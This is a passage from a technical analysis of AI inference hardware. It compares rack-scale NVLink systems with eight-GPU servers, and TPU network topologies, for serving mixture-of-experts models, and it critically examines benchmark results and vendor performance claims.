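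At the lower rates, prefill can run in a different data centre from decoding. Moonshot AI's case study uses an internal hybrid model with a trillion parameters. One cluster has 32 H200s for prefill, and another has 64 H20s, which have less computing power, for decoding and short prompts. The link between them carries about 12.5 GB/s in total. Only prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, about half of all requests, go to the H200 cluster. Long prompts suit this setup better because computation grows faster with prompt length than the cache does, so the H200s produce less cache data per second.

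The transfers use 1.6 GB/s on average, or 13% of the link. Throughput is 54% higher than with 96 H20s in one cluster, and the slowest tenth of requests begin at 3.5 seconds instead of 9.7. But H200s cost more than H20s, and at equal cost the gain in throughput is only about 15%. These results come from a mathematical model based on measured processing times, with requests arriving steadily, so performance could be worse under real traffic with sudden peaks.

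Models with large caches are much harder to serve this way. In an example from *Lynx* (2026), a 23.5 GB cache takes about two seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second and more than half a second at 400. *KVServe* (2026) reports that the transfer can become the main bottleneck on cloud servers connected by ordinary Ethernet, and it compresses the cache before sending it. *SmartGen* (2026) sends only the entries that attention is likely to use. Compression also takes time, and Yoon and Yu cite findings that sending uncompressed data is faster once the connection exceeds 50 to 110 gigabits per second (about 6 to 14 GB/s).

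### Bursts that can wait a few milliseconds

Cache transfers come in bursts, mostly in one direction, and a delay of several milliseconds does little harm. The system transfers a prompt's cache once, before decoding begins, so a delay affects the first token but not the hundreds or thousands that follow. A thousand kilometres of fibre adds 5 milliseconds to the wait for the first token, which often exceeds a second. If the same distance separated DeepSeek-V3's experts, the 116 exchanges in each forward pass would add at least 0.58 seconds.

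Yoon and Yu tested this tolerance with optical switches that use moving mirrors or similar mechanical parts. These switches are cheap to run but need 25 to 50 milliseconds to set up a new connection, thousands of times too long for the exchanges inside an MoE layer. For cache transfers, however, the system can set up the connection while prefill is running. In the simulation, the share of agent requests that met their response-time target was within 0.4 percentage points of the share on the best conventional network. A conventional network whose upper levels could carry only a third of the GPUs' traffic did almost as well if it routed data around congestion.

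This kind of planning is possible because, as *ARK* points out, the system knows the destination, size and start time of every transfer by the time prefill ends. DeepSeek also fits cache transfers into the gaps between more urgent messages. Its network reserves about 99% of bandwidth for exchanges inside the model, which come in bursts of less than a millisecond, and the cache transfers use whatever capacity is free at other times. This largely removes the competition between cache and expert traffic that Zhao and colleagues complained about.

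The prefill and decoding pools don't need to share a scale-up domain. Each needs fast links among its own chips, but an ordinary scale-out network can usually carry the cache from one pool to the other. Adding users adds more transfers, but each is still between one prefill group and one decoding group. An operator can still put both pools in one rack and move the cache over NVLink.

Even when agents use as much bandwidth per GPU as gradient exchange does, a late transfer delays only one request. An operator can also reduce cache traffic without changing the answers, by sending sessions back to the same server or by running prompt processing and token generation on the same chips. Serving therefore has more ways than training to work within a limit on traffic between groups.

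## Measured gains from rack-scale links in serving

If racks help mainly by allowing wide expert groups, they should beat separate servers at some speeds but not at others. The most detailed public test is InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on many kinds of hardware. For each configuration, it records interactivity for users and the total number of prompt and answer tokens each GPU processes per second. Comparing two systems at the same interactivity shows how much more work one does per GPU when answers are equally fast.

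### DeepSeek R1 on a rack and on servers

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports May 2026 tests of two systems with GPUs of the same generation. NVLink connects GPUs in groups of 72 in the GB200 NVL72 and groups of eight in the B200 system. Data travels between servers over Ethernet at 50 GB/s per GPU. Both systems ran the same serving software with 4-bit weights, speculative decoding and separate pools for prefill and decoding. Prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each.

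The cost ratio below is the servers' cost per token divided by the rack's, so a ratio above 1 means the rack is cheaper. The ratio at 90 tokens per second is based on SemiAnalysis's assumed prices of $2.21 per GPU-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers.

| Tokens per second per user | Rack, tokens per second per GPU | Servers, tokens per second per GPU | Throughput ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
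| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 90 | 7,796 | 4,512 | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

At 25 tokens per second, the rack's higher price cancels almost all of its advantage. At 125, its tokens cost about a quarter as much as the servers'. Above about 225, the servers' tokens are cheaper, and only the servers reached 300.

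Every server configuration SemiAnalysis lists keeps each expert group within eight GPUs, so the servers' expert traffic never used Ethernet. This contradicts its explanation that slow expert exchanges over Ethernet cause the hump in the middle. The test measured how much wide groups gain over narrow ones, but not how badly a wide group would run over Ethernet.

The published configurations show why width matters only in the middle. The figures in the table below assume that the requests in progress are split evenly among the groups, and they exclude draft tokens.

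| Speed range | Rack | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (18 and 21 tokens per second per user) | Groups of 4 GPUs, about 100 tokens per expert | Groups of 4 GPUs, about 70 tokens per expert |
| Middle (91 and 102) | One group of 32 GPUs, about 70 tokens per expert | Groups of 8 GPUs, about 5 tokens per expert |
| Fast (286 and 309) | Groups of 8 GPUs, one user per group | Groups of 8 GPUs, one or two users per group |

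Li and colleagues found the same pattern in single MoE layers, where a wider group of GPUs helped most at intermediate batch sizes. With large batches, even four GPUs have plenty of tokens for every expert, and with small batches there are too few users to pool.

At both ends, the best configurations on the two systems used groups of the same size, and their throughput mostly differed by no more than 20%. Differences other than group size, such as the processors that control the GPUs, therefore probably explain little of the lead in the middle. Similarly, vLLM (2026) found that GB300 racks processed only 12% more tokens per GPU than B300 servers when prefill and decoding shared the same GPUs.

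In MLPerf, an industry-wide benchmark suite, a rack of GPUs had no per-GPU advantage over a single server when running DeepSeek R1 in the offline test, which sets no speed requirement for individual users. *AI Inference* lists 289,712 tokens per second for 72 GB200s in a rack, or 4,024 per GPU, and 33,379 for eight B200s in a server, or 4,172 per GPU. A GB300 rack reached 5,842 per GPU. Its links are no faster than the GB200's, so the improvement probably comes from the newer chip, which has 1.5 times the 4-bit computing speed.

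For a single user, one server can be faster than a rack if its software is better. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test of TileRT, which compiles the whole decoding process into one continuously running routine so the GPUs don't have to start thousands of separate ones. With GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, it generated 340 tokens per second for one user on an eight-GPU B200 server. The previous best was 181, on a GB300 rack with conventional software. TileRT's tokens are expensive because each decoding server handles only one request at a time, but the test shows that the rack's extra links don't help when there is only one user.

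### How firm the peak figure is

SemiAnalysis leads its article with the 4.39-fold gain at 125 tokens per second, but it doesn't seem to have measured the rack at that speed. Its list of configurations has rack results at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, with none in between. The figure of 4,130 tokens per GPU appears to come from a curve drawn between those points. SemiAnalysis describes the equivalent figures in a later comparison as interpolated.

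The estimated lead at 125 tokens per second depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because throughput falls from 7,698 to 1,149 between the two data points. A straight line gives a throughput of 4,660 and a lead of 5.0 times. If throughput instead fell by the same percentage with each extra token per second, it would be 3,190 and the lead would be 3.4 times.

The measured points alone allow an even wider range. At 126 tokens per second per user, the servers processed 898 tokens per GPU. The rack can process at least the 1,149 it reached at a higher speed, and presumably no more than the 7,698 it reached at 91, so its throughput is between 1.3 and 8.6 times the servers'. The estimates are firmer at the rack's own measured points, because the server results on either side are closer together. The rack's throughput is about 1.7 times the servers' at 91 tokens per second and 2.3 times at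 164. The ratio is probably higher between those speeds, because the servers' throughput drops steeply after 74, but 4.39 is only an estimate.

### Kimi K2.5 and unequal setups

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* covers tests from March and April 2026 on a trillion-parameter model, with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The GB200 rack peaked at 12,587 tokens per second per GPU and the B200 system at 4,021, a ratio of 3.13 that doesn't depend on interpolation. The B200 system gave each user 29 tokens per second at its peak, while the rack gave each user 36 at close to its own peak throughput.

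The setups differed in several other ways, though. The rack had separate pools for prefill and decoding, while the B200s did both on the same GPUs. SemiAnalysis tested the B200s with at most 64 requests at a time and the rack with up to 4,096. It says the B200s were saturated at 64, but doubling the requests from 32 to 64 still raised their throughput by 29%.

The B200 group may also have been unusually small. SemiAnalysis describes a pool of 16 GPUs, but its figures fit a group of four. The system served 64 requests at 29.3 output tokens per second each, with eight prompt tokens for every output token. That makes about 16,900 tokens per second in total, or 4.2 times the reported rate per GPU. Four B200s can hold the model, but the weights leave only about 20 GB per GPU for users' caches. Using all eight GPUs in the server would have left about 90 GB per GPU.

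The rack reached its highest throughput with a decode pool of eight GPUs using EP8, which would fit in one ordinary server, and each user received 23 tokens per second. A group of 16 GPUs matched that throughput while giving each user 36 tokens per second, so the wider group improved speed. But the threefold lead also reflects larger batches, separate pools and more memory for caches. Between 78 and 97 tokens per second per user, both systems used four-GPU expert groups, and the rack led by only about 10%.

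Later results for the same model family also favour racks. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72* puts a GB300 rack 3.6 times ahead of B300 servers at 61 tokens per second per user. An older GB200 rack was almost four times cheaper than the same servers at the lowest of three speeds SemiAnalysis compared, but only 9% cheaper at the middle one. The size of a rack's advantage can therefore vary widely with speed, even with the same model and hardware.

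### A large gain with identical links

Memory can have as large an effect as the network. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks that both link 72 GPUs with the same NVLink bandwidth. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit computing speed of the GB200. When serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the GB300 processed 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU at 27 tokens per second per user. It was also 2.31 times cheaper per token, although each GPU cost 20% more.

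SemiAnalysis explains that the model's weights left the GB200 too little memory for the large prefill batches needed to supply a big decode pool. The GB300 used 28 GPUs for prefill and 32 for decoding, with experts spread over groups of 16. The nearest GB200 configurations also had 32 decoding GPUs but used no expert parallelism, so some of the gap may come from the software setup.

At their highest throughput, the GB200 and GB300 racks both used eight-way expert parallelism (EP8). The GB300's throughput was only 1.24 times the GB200's, and their costs per token were almost equal. In a later SemiAnalysis test on traffic from coding agents, the GB300's advantage nearly disappeared at some speeds. At 111 tokens per second per user, it was only 1% ahead, and the GB200 was cheaper.

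### Coding agents

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX, a test that replays real sessions of a coding agent. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that the median request to DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The system takes most of the input from its cache, and those tokens count toward throughput, so throughput looks much higher than in the older tests.

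SemiAnalysis publishes three comparisons of a rack with servers on this traffic. The first, between the GB300 and the B300, is the closest to a like-for-like test because both belong to the same generation. The other two are *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) and a page on the GB300 and B200. The table gives the rack's lead per GPU, with the cost ratio in brackets.

| Systems | Lower speed | Middle speed | Higher speed |
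|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack and B300 servers | 4.1 at 90 (4.1) | 2.9 at 155 (2.9) | 1.5 at 220 (1.5) |
| GB200 rack and B300 servers | 1.9 at 111 (2.3) | 2.3 at 169 (2.8) | 1.2 at 227 (1.5) |
| GB300 rack and B200 servers | 2.4 at 96 (1.8) | 0.9 at 159 (0.6) | 1.1 at 222 (0.9) |

These results are less stable than they look. At about 90 tokens per second per user, the older B200 processes roughly twice as many tokens per GPU as the B300, even though the B300 has more memory and computing power. The B300 configurations were probably poorly tuned, which would exaggerate the fourfold lead in the first row. At about 157 tokens per second per user, the GB300's throughput is listed as about 20,200 on one page and 6,900 on another.

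SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives another pair of results, 14,626 for the B200 at 159 tokens per second and 21,937 for the GB300 at 168. In these results, the GB300 rack leads by a factor of at least 1.5 at a speed where the table above shows it behind. Engineers keep submitting new configurations, so a single snapshot is weak evidence about the hardware.

SemiAnalysis compared tokens per megawatt on this model for the GB200 rack and same-generation B200 servers. The rack's advantage again rose and then fell as the speed per user increased. The rack was 20% behind the servers at the lowest of three speeds, 65% ahead at 169 tokens per second per user, and level at 227.

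How SemiAnalysis counts chips adds to the uncertainty. When a system uses separate GPUs for prefill and decoding, SemiAnalysis divides some totals by the number of GPUs in only one of those pools, and it warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those of systems that use the same GPUs for both. Token speed also leaves out the wait for the first token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that this wait is longer on racks serving many agents at once, because they receive more bursts of new sub-agents whose prompts aren't in the cache.

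Racks outperform B200 servers on Kimi K3, a model too large for one B200 server. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that the GB200 rack performed 1.94 times as well as B200 servers at 106 tokens per second per user and 1.81 times as well at 146. The GB300 rack performed 4.9 times as well as the same servers at 110 tokens per second per user and 6.0 times as well at 148. Since the two racks have the same links, the GB300's advantage of 2.4 to 3.3 times over the GB200 must come from its memory, computing speed or software.

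Software also held back the B200. Quilici and colleagues explain that an operator can split Kimi K3 across B200 servers with a pipeline, but that vLLM couldn't combine a pipeline with speculative decoding until shortly before their article.

A B300 server has barely enough memory to hold Kimi K3. At 161 tokens per second per user, each token cost 4.6 times as much on that server as on a GB300 rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*. The hourly costs per GPU were almost the same, at $2.31 and $2.26, so nearly all of the difference comes from throughput. The B300 server probably has lower throughput largely because the model leaves little memory for caches.

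Servers can do more work per dollar than racks on smaller models. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found this for both B200 and B300 servers on MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters. The best layout used tensor parallelism across two B300s. SemiAnalysis blames immature software for the racks' weaker results, since the program that assigned requests to GPUs became a bottleneck and nobody had tuned wide expert parallelism for this model. Better software could change the result, but a 72-GPU rack has little to offer a model that already runs well on two GPUs.

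For Kimi K3 responses that took 40 to 60 seconds in total, AMD's eight-GPU MI355X servers gave more performance per dollar than a GB300 rack running vLLM. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, the GB300 rack was about eight to nine times cheaper per token at the three speeds in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. These comparisons combine differences in chips, software and networks, so they are weak evidence about the links. AMD's 72-GPU system, which uses the newer MI455X, would be a better test. As of August 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the system's first results later that year.

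SemiAnalysis's estimates of the extra cost of a rack have also fallen. A GB200 cost 13% more per hour than a B200 in the May comparison but 8% more by July ($1.86 against $1.73). At that premium, a modest gain in throughput would make the rack cheaper per token.

### NVIDIA's tenfold claims

NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* says that a GB200 rack runs large MoE models ten times faster than an eight-GPU H200 server from the previous generation, at a tenth of the cost per token. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the larger NVLink domain with those of a new chip, faster memory and lower-precision arithmetic.

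Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, an analysis of InferenceX data from December 2025, helps separate some of these effects. At 25 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1, the GB200 rack processed about ten times as many tokens per GPU as the H200, but only about twice as many as a B200 server. The B200 server therefore achieved most of the tenfold gain, roughly a factor of five, without a rack. Part of that factor came from running a 4-bit version of the model on the newer chips and an 8-bit version on the H200.

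The rack's lead over the B200 was much larger at higher speeds, reaching 5.3 times at 60 tokens per second and 6.5 times at 75. By May 2026, those leads had fallen to 1.20 and 1.35 times. The December data came from single B200 servers, whereas in the May tests the servers also had separate prefill and decoding pools. Software had improved too, and the test settings may have differed, so the separate pools can't explain the whole change. Still, much of the rack's apparent advantage in 2025 seems to have come from the software that ran on it.

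The price gap also depends on the buyer. Signal65 used the cloud company CoreWeave's list prices, $10.50 per GPU-hour for the GB200 and $6.31 for the H200. At about 1.7 times the price, a tenfold gain in throughput cuts the cost per token by a factor of six. Signal65 reached a factor of 12 by assuming a gain of about twentyfold, which falls between its results at 25 and 60 tokens per second.

NVIDIA has since made larger claims with the same kind of baseline. In August 2026, it reported that a GB300 rack processed up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* credits the first result to the larger NVLink domain and matching software, without mentioning the newer chip. The factor of 80 is even less informative, because Kimi K3 doesn't fit in one H200 server and, as Quilici and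 colleagues point out, developers had not focused on optimizing it for Hopper GPUs.

CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on a newer Rubin rack as on a GB200 rack, with both serving DeepSeek R1. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the GB200 figures came from 2025 software. They put the gain at 5.4 times when the comparison uses GB200 results from July 2026. Both racks link 72 GPUs, so neither figure shows whether a rack is better than a server.

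### How many of the 72 chips the tests used

None of these tests used an expert group wider than 32 GPUs. The table lists the largest decode pool and the widest expert group among the configurations SemiAnalysis describes.

| Test | System | Largest decode pool | Widest expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | GB200 rack | 32 GPUs | 32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B200 servers | 40 GPUs | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB200 rack | 16 GPUs | 16 |
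| Kimi K2.5 | B200 servers | No separate pool | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fixed lengths | GB200 rack | 32 GPUs | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fixed lengths | GB300 rack | 68 GPUs | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents | GB200 rack | 12 GPUs | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents | GB300 rack | 32 GPUs | 32 |

Only the pool of 68 GPUs came close to filling a rack, and it used no expert parallelism. It handled just 18 requests at a time, probably on many small replicas. The benchmarks are therefore evidence for an NVLink domain of up to about 32 GPUs. The rest of the rack can run prefill or another replica, but those jobs don't need NVLink connections to the decoding group.

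NVIDIA found a gain of up to 1.8 times for EP32 over EP8 within one rack, at 100 tokens per second per user, which is the best guide to the effect of width alone. At that speed, the rack beat the servers by a factor of 2.23. The settings weren't identical, but width could plausibly account for most of that lead.

The tests did not include B200 or B300 servers that spread DeepSeek R1's experts over 32 GPUs using the scale-out network, as DeepSeek did on Hopper servers. At 91 tokens per second per user, each decoding GPU in the rack generated about 5,300 tokens per second. The servers' GPUs, working in groups of eight, each generated about 1,560 tokens per second at a slightly higher speed per user. With DeepSeek's 11 MB of expert traffic per token, matching the rack's rate over the servers' scale-out network would take about 58 GB/s per GPU, more than the 50 GB/s that network provides.

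The earlier estimate for DeepSeek's servers implies that a network of this speed could carry about 3,600 tokens per second per GPU. Rejected draft tokens and fixed delays would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. Wide groups on ordinary servers might therefore close part of the gap at this speed, but would probably not match the rack.

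## The systems built for serving

Several companies now sell scale-up domains much larger than the 32-GPU expert groups in those benchmarks. A chip takes years to design, so its network is evidence of what the maker expected customers to need. It is weaker evidence about serving alone, because makers also sell most of these systems for training.

The table gives one-way bandwidths. The Groq figure assumes that NVIDIA's advertised 2.5 TB/s adds the two directions together.

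| System | Chips in the domain | Bandwidth per chip | Network | Maker's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | Switched | Training and inference |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | Switched | Training and inference |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | 256 | 1,250 GB/s | Direct links | Inference |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | 3D torus | Training and inference |
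| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 1,200 GB/s | 3D torus | Large-scale pre-training |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 1,200 GB/s | Boardfly | Serving and post-training |

NVIDIA markets the Rubin rack for "every phase of AI". It promises that, compared with Blackwell, the rack will train MoE models on a quarter as many GPUs and serve tokens at a tenth of the cost. Google sells Ironwood for large-scale training, reinforcement learning and low-latency serving, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). Because both systems are sold for such a broad range of work, it is hard to tell which job determined the size of each system's domain.

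NVIDIA's domains will soon extend beyond one rack. SemiAnalysis reports that the company has announced the multi-rack systems Rubin Ultra NVL576 and Feynman NVL1152, whose names imply 576 and 1,152 GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 already links 384 accelerators optically through two layers of switches. By Xu and colleagues' figures, each of its Ascend 910C chips has about a third of the 16-bit computing speed of an NVIDIA B200, so all 384 together match about 133 B200s. Huawei may therefore need a large domain partly to make up for slower chips.

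AMD's MI300X and MI325X systems link only eight GPUs. Its planned 72-GPU system would match the size of NVIDIA's racks.

### Switches, meshes and tori

In a 72-GPU rack, every GPU connects to a set of switches, so all other GPUs are equally close. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports nine trays of switches in a Rubin rack. A GPU can send its full bandwidth to any one of the others or divide it among all 71. Congestion occurs mainly when several GPUs send to the same one at once. The number of ports on the switches limits how many GPUs can be connected this way. A second layer of switches raises that limit but adds delay and more places where data can queue.

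AMD's eight-GPU systems use a full mesh, in which each GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven. This avoids switches, but a GPU can use only a seventh of its bandwidth to send data directly to any one other GPU. If a mixture-of-experts model routes most tokens to experts on one GPU, the links to the others are partly idle. The number of links also grows with the square of the number of chips, so a full mesh is practical only for small groups.

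Google's torus is a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects to its six nearest neighbours. The last chip in each row connects back to the first, so every row forms a ring. Each chip needs only six links however large the grid becomes, which lets Google join thousands of chips. The basic unit is a cube of 64 chips in one rack, and optical switches join cubes into larger grids. These switches use mirrors to change which fibres connect and can bypass a failed chip in seconds, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026).

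The drawback is that data for a distant chip takes up a link on every hop. This matters little for the merges in data and tensor parallelism, because the chips can pass pieces around a ring, sending only to their neighbours. It matters more for expert exchange, because the router may send data to an expert on any chip in the group.

### How distance slows expert exchange

Each Ironwood link carries about 100 GB/s in each direction, according to LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026). In a ring of $n$ chips, the average distance to a randomly chosen chip is $n/4$ hops, so each byte uses $n/4$ links on average. A chip has two links in each ring. If every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, the longest side of the grid sets the limit:

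$$B_{\text{all-to-all}} \approx \frac{2 \times 100}{n/4} = \frac{800}{n}\ \text{GB/s per chip}.$$

The table applies this formula to several grid sizes that Google offers. It assumes that every row wraps around and that no link is busier than the average for its direction, so real rates would be lower.

| Grid | Chips | Average hops | Most hops | Highest all-to-all rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
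| 2×2×4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 200 GB/s |
| 4×4×4 | 64 | 3 | 6 | 200 GB/s |
| 8×8×8 | 512 | 6 | 12 | 100 GB/s |
| 8×8×16 | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 50 GB/s |

Expert exchange in DeepSeek-V3 needs 88 to 176 GB/s per chip in prefill and about 220 GB/s in decoding, by the earlier estimates. A 64-chip Ironwood grid can supply roughly that much, but a 1,024-chip grid can supply only 50 GB/s, no more than the scale-out network of a GB200 rack. Ironwood's domain for spreading one set of experts is therefore closer to 64 chips than to 9,216 under Xu and colleagues' performance-based definition.

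This casts some doubt on Ibarra and colleagues' claim that TPU pods allow much wider expert groups than a 72-GPU rack. Such groups would fit in the pod, but each chip would have less bandwidth for the exchange as the group grew. Software could reduce the problem by placing experts used together on nearby chips, although the router would still have to send some tokens to distant ones.

LMSYS engineers served Ling-2.6-1T, a trillion-parameter MoE model, on 16 Ironwood chips in a 2×2×4 grid. For 16,384 tokens of prefill, they calculated that dispatch and combine would take at least 0.34 milliseconds per layer if the distance between chips made no difference. Because data travels two hops on average, that minimum doubles to 0.67 milliseconds.

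The two exchanges took about 2.4 milliseconds when nothing overlapped with them. A new program that combines the exchanges with the expert computation hid about 1.8 milliseconds of that time, and the whole layer then took 2.42 milliseconds. Removing all the experts' matrix multiplications would have shortened the layer's time by only 2.2%, because the chips spent most of it moving and rearranging data.

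The engineers also tried sending tokens in stages, along one dimension of the grid at a time. DeepSeek uses a similar method to reduce traffic between servers, but on this grid it nearly doubled the total traffic. With 8-bit data, one exchange took 1.88 milliseconds when done in stages and 1.34 milliseconds when every token went straight to its destination.

Another way to handle a torus is to avoid the irregular exchange. When Google engineers served Qwen3.5-397B, another MoE model, they sent every token to all the devices in the group and added up the results. This sends more data than necessary, but the amount doesn't depend on the router's choices, so the delay is predictable. The method suits small groups better than large ones, since the number of copies grows with the group.

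Fixed delays matter on these chips too. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, Google's engineers merged two small exchanges into one and saved about 80 µs per layer. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the savings add up to 4.64 milliseconds over the model's 58 MoE layers, almost a quarter of the time available for each token at 50 tokens per second.

However, Ibarra and colleagues report that a torus in many cases has a shorter delay than NVIDIA's switches when expert messages are small. They had not yet published the measurements, but the result is plausible for a small grid, where even the furthest chip is only a few hops away.

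### How much of a pod one model uses

Customers rarely use a whole TPU pod for one model. They use a slice, a group of chips that works as a separate grid. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists common slices of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 2,048 chips, and the published serving examples are all near the bottom of that range:

- Google served Qwen3.5-397B on a single four-chip host. The weights take up about 400 GB, roughly half the host's memory.
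- LMSYS used 16 chips for Ling-2.6-1T.
- Liang, Goel and Singh, in *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood*, describe splitting that MoE model 16 ways. They call the parts chips, but software treats each Ironwood chip as two devices, so the slice may have had only eight.

The memory bound gives similar numbers for larger models. Each Ironwood chip has 192 GiB (about 206 GB) of memory. If 80% of it is usable, Kimi K3's weights need at least 10 chips, and the smallest slice Google lists that would fit them has 16. A full pod could hold 576 independent 16-chip replicas.

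These examples probably understate what Google uses for its own models. Ibarra and colleagues note that Google has run prefill and decoding on separate chips for years, while the public software still lacks a fully optimised way to do so. The documentation also understates the number of chips used for training. Google Cloud's reference examples for Ironwood use 64 chips to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 for DeepSeek, far fewer than a developer would use for a full training run. The small slices show that a large MoE model can run on a tiny part of a pod, but a bigger slice might still bring benefits.

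An operator can also use several slices for one service. Google's *TPU Dynamic Slicing on GKE with Kueue and LeaderWorkerSet* sets up prefill and decoding on separate slices, with a router coordinating them. The operator can resize the slices as demand changes, which makes a large pod useful for serving even if no replica fills it. In NVIDIA's racks, similarly, one expert group uses only part of the available domain.

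### Google's separate network for serving

Google's eighth-generation TPUs give much better evidence of what serving needs, because Google designed separate systems for training and serving. It announced both in April 2026. Gupta and Mugazambi write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) that the infrastructure requirements of pre-training, post-training and real-time serving "have diverged".

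The 8t and 8i have the same scale-up bandwidth, 19.2 terabits per second counting both directions, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. This is twice Ironwood's. Google evidently thought a serving chip needed links as fast as a training chip's. The 8i has about a third more memory and memory bandwidth than the 8t and 20% less 4-bit computing speed, which suits decoding.

The networks differ in size and shape. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the 3D torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. The serving chip, TPU 8i, has pods about an eighth of that size, with up to 1,024 of their 1,152 chips active. They use a new arrangement called Boardfly, which has three levels:

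1. Four chips on a board form a ring.
2. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, with copper links between every pair of boards.
3. Up to 36 groups connect to one another through optical switches.

Boardfly replaces many of the short steps in a torus with long direct links between groups of chips. Among 1,024 chips, the longest path falls from 16 hops to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the torus works well for dense training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but slows the all-to-all exchanges of MoE and reasoning models. They report that Boardfly cuts delay by up to 50% in communication-heavy workloads. The 8i also has a dedicated unit for combining results, which cuts the on-chip part of the delay by up to a factor of five.

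Google's choices therefore suggest that inference and training networks are converging in bandwidth per chip but not in domain size or topology. The smaller pod is still large by NVIDIA's standards. By xpu.pub's count, it is also 4.5 times as big as Google's previous inference pod, which implies the earlier one had 256 chips. Google may expect single models to spread over hundreds of chips, or it may want room for many slices. The 32-chip groups are the same size as the widest expert groups in the NVIDIA benchmarks, so a replica of that size would seldom need the longer optical paths.

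The networks outside the pod also reflect the two jobs. Ironwood has 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s) per chip for traffic that leaves the pod, which is 48 times less than the bandwidth inside. At the edge of a Blackwell rack, bandwidth drops by a factor of 9 to 18. Google can accept the steeper drop because so much of a job fits inside a pod.

For the 8t, Google raised the outer bandwidth up to fourfold with its Virgo network. Virgo provides 47 petabits per second across 134,000 chips, or about 44 GB/s per chip. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that Google based Virgo's bandwidth on the needs of trillion-parameter training and designed Boardfly for reasoning models. Gupta and Mugazambi also present Virgo as part of the training system. This role fits the gradient traffic that training sends between pods.

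### Inference products with large and small domains

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips designed only for inference, has a larger domain than NVIDIA's training racks. Each of its 256 chips, called language processing units (LPUs), has just 0.5 GB of memory, but that memory is on the chip, and NVIDIA lists its bandwidth at 150 TB/s. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory at 19.2 TB/s. LPUs can therefore read weights much faster than a GPU, but one model has to be spread over many chips. A whole rack holds only 128 GB in this fast memory, so the 555 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would fill more than four racks.

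The links between LPUs carry 640 TB/s in total, about three times as much as NVLink carries in a Rubin rack. In this design, serving needs a large, fast domain because each chip has so little memory. Training would be impractical on such chips because it needs several times as much memory per parameter as serving.

NVIDIA sells the LPX as an addition to Rubin racks and says that the GPUs and LPUs "jointly compute every layer" of a model. SemiAnalysis describes the technique as separating attention from the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that contains the experts. Data then has to pass from one kind of chip to the other and back in every layer, rather than once per request as in ordinary disaggregated serving.

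Serving a user 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding allows 1 millisecond per token. In a 60-layer model, that leaves about 8 µs for each of 120 crossings, even if the computation takes no time. A signal takes 5 µs to travel a kilometre of fibre, so the racks have to be close together. Separate serving groups can generally tolerate slow connections. This exchange is an exception, although it still stays within one replica.

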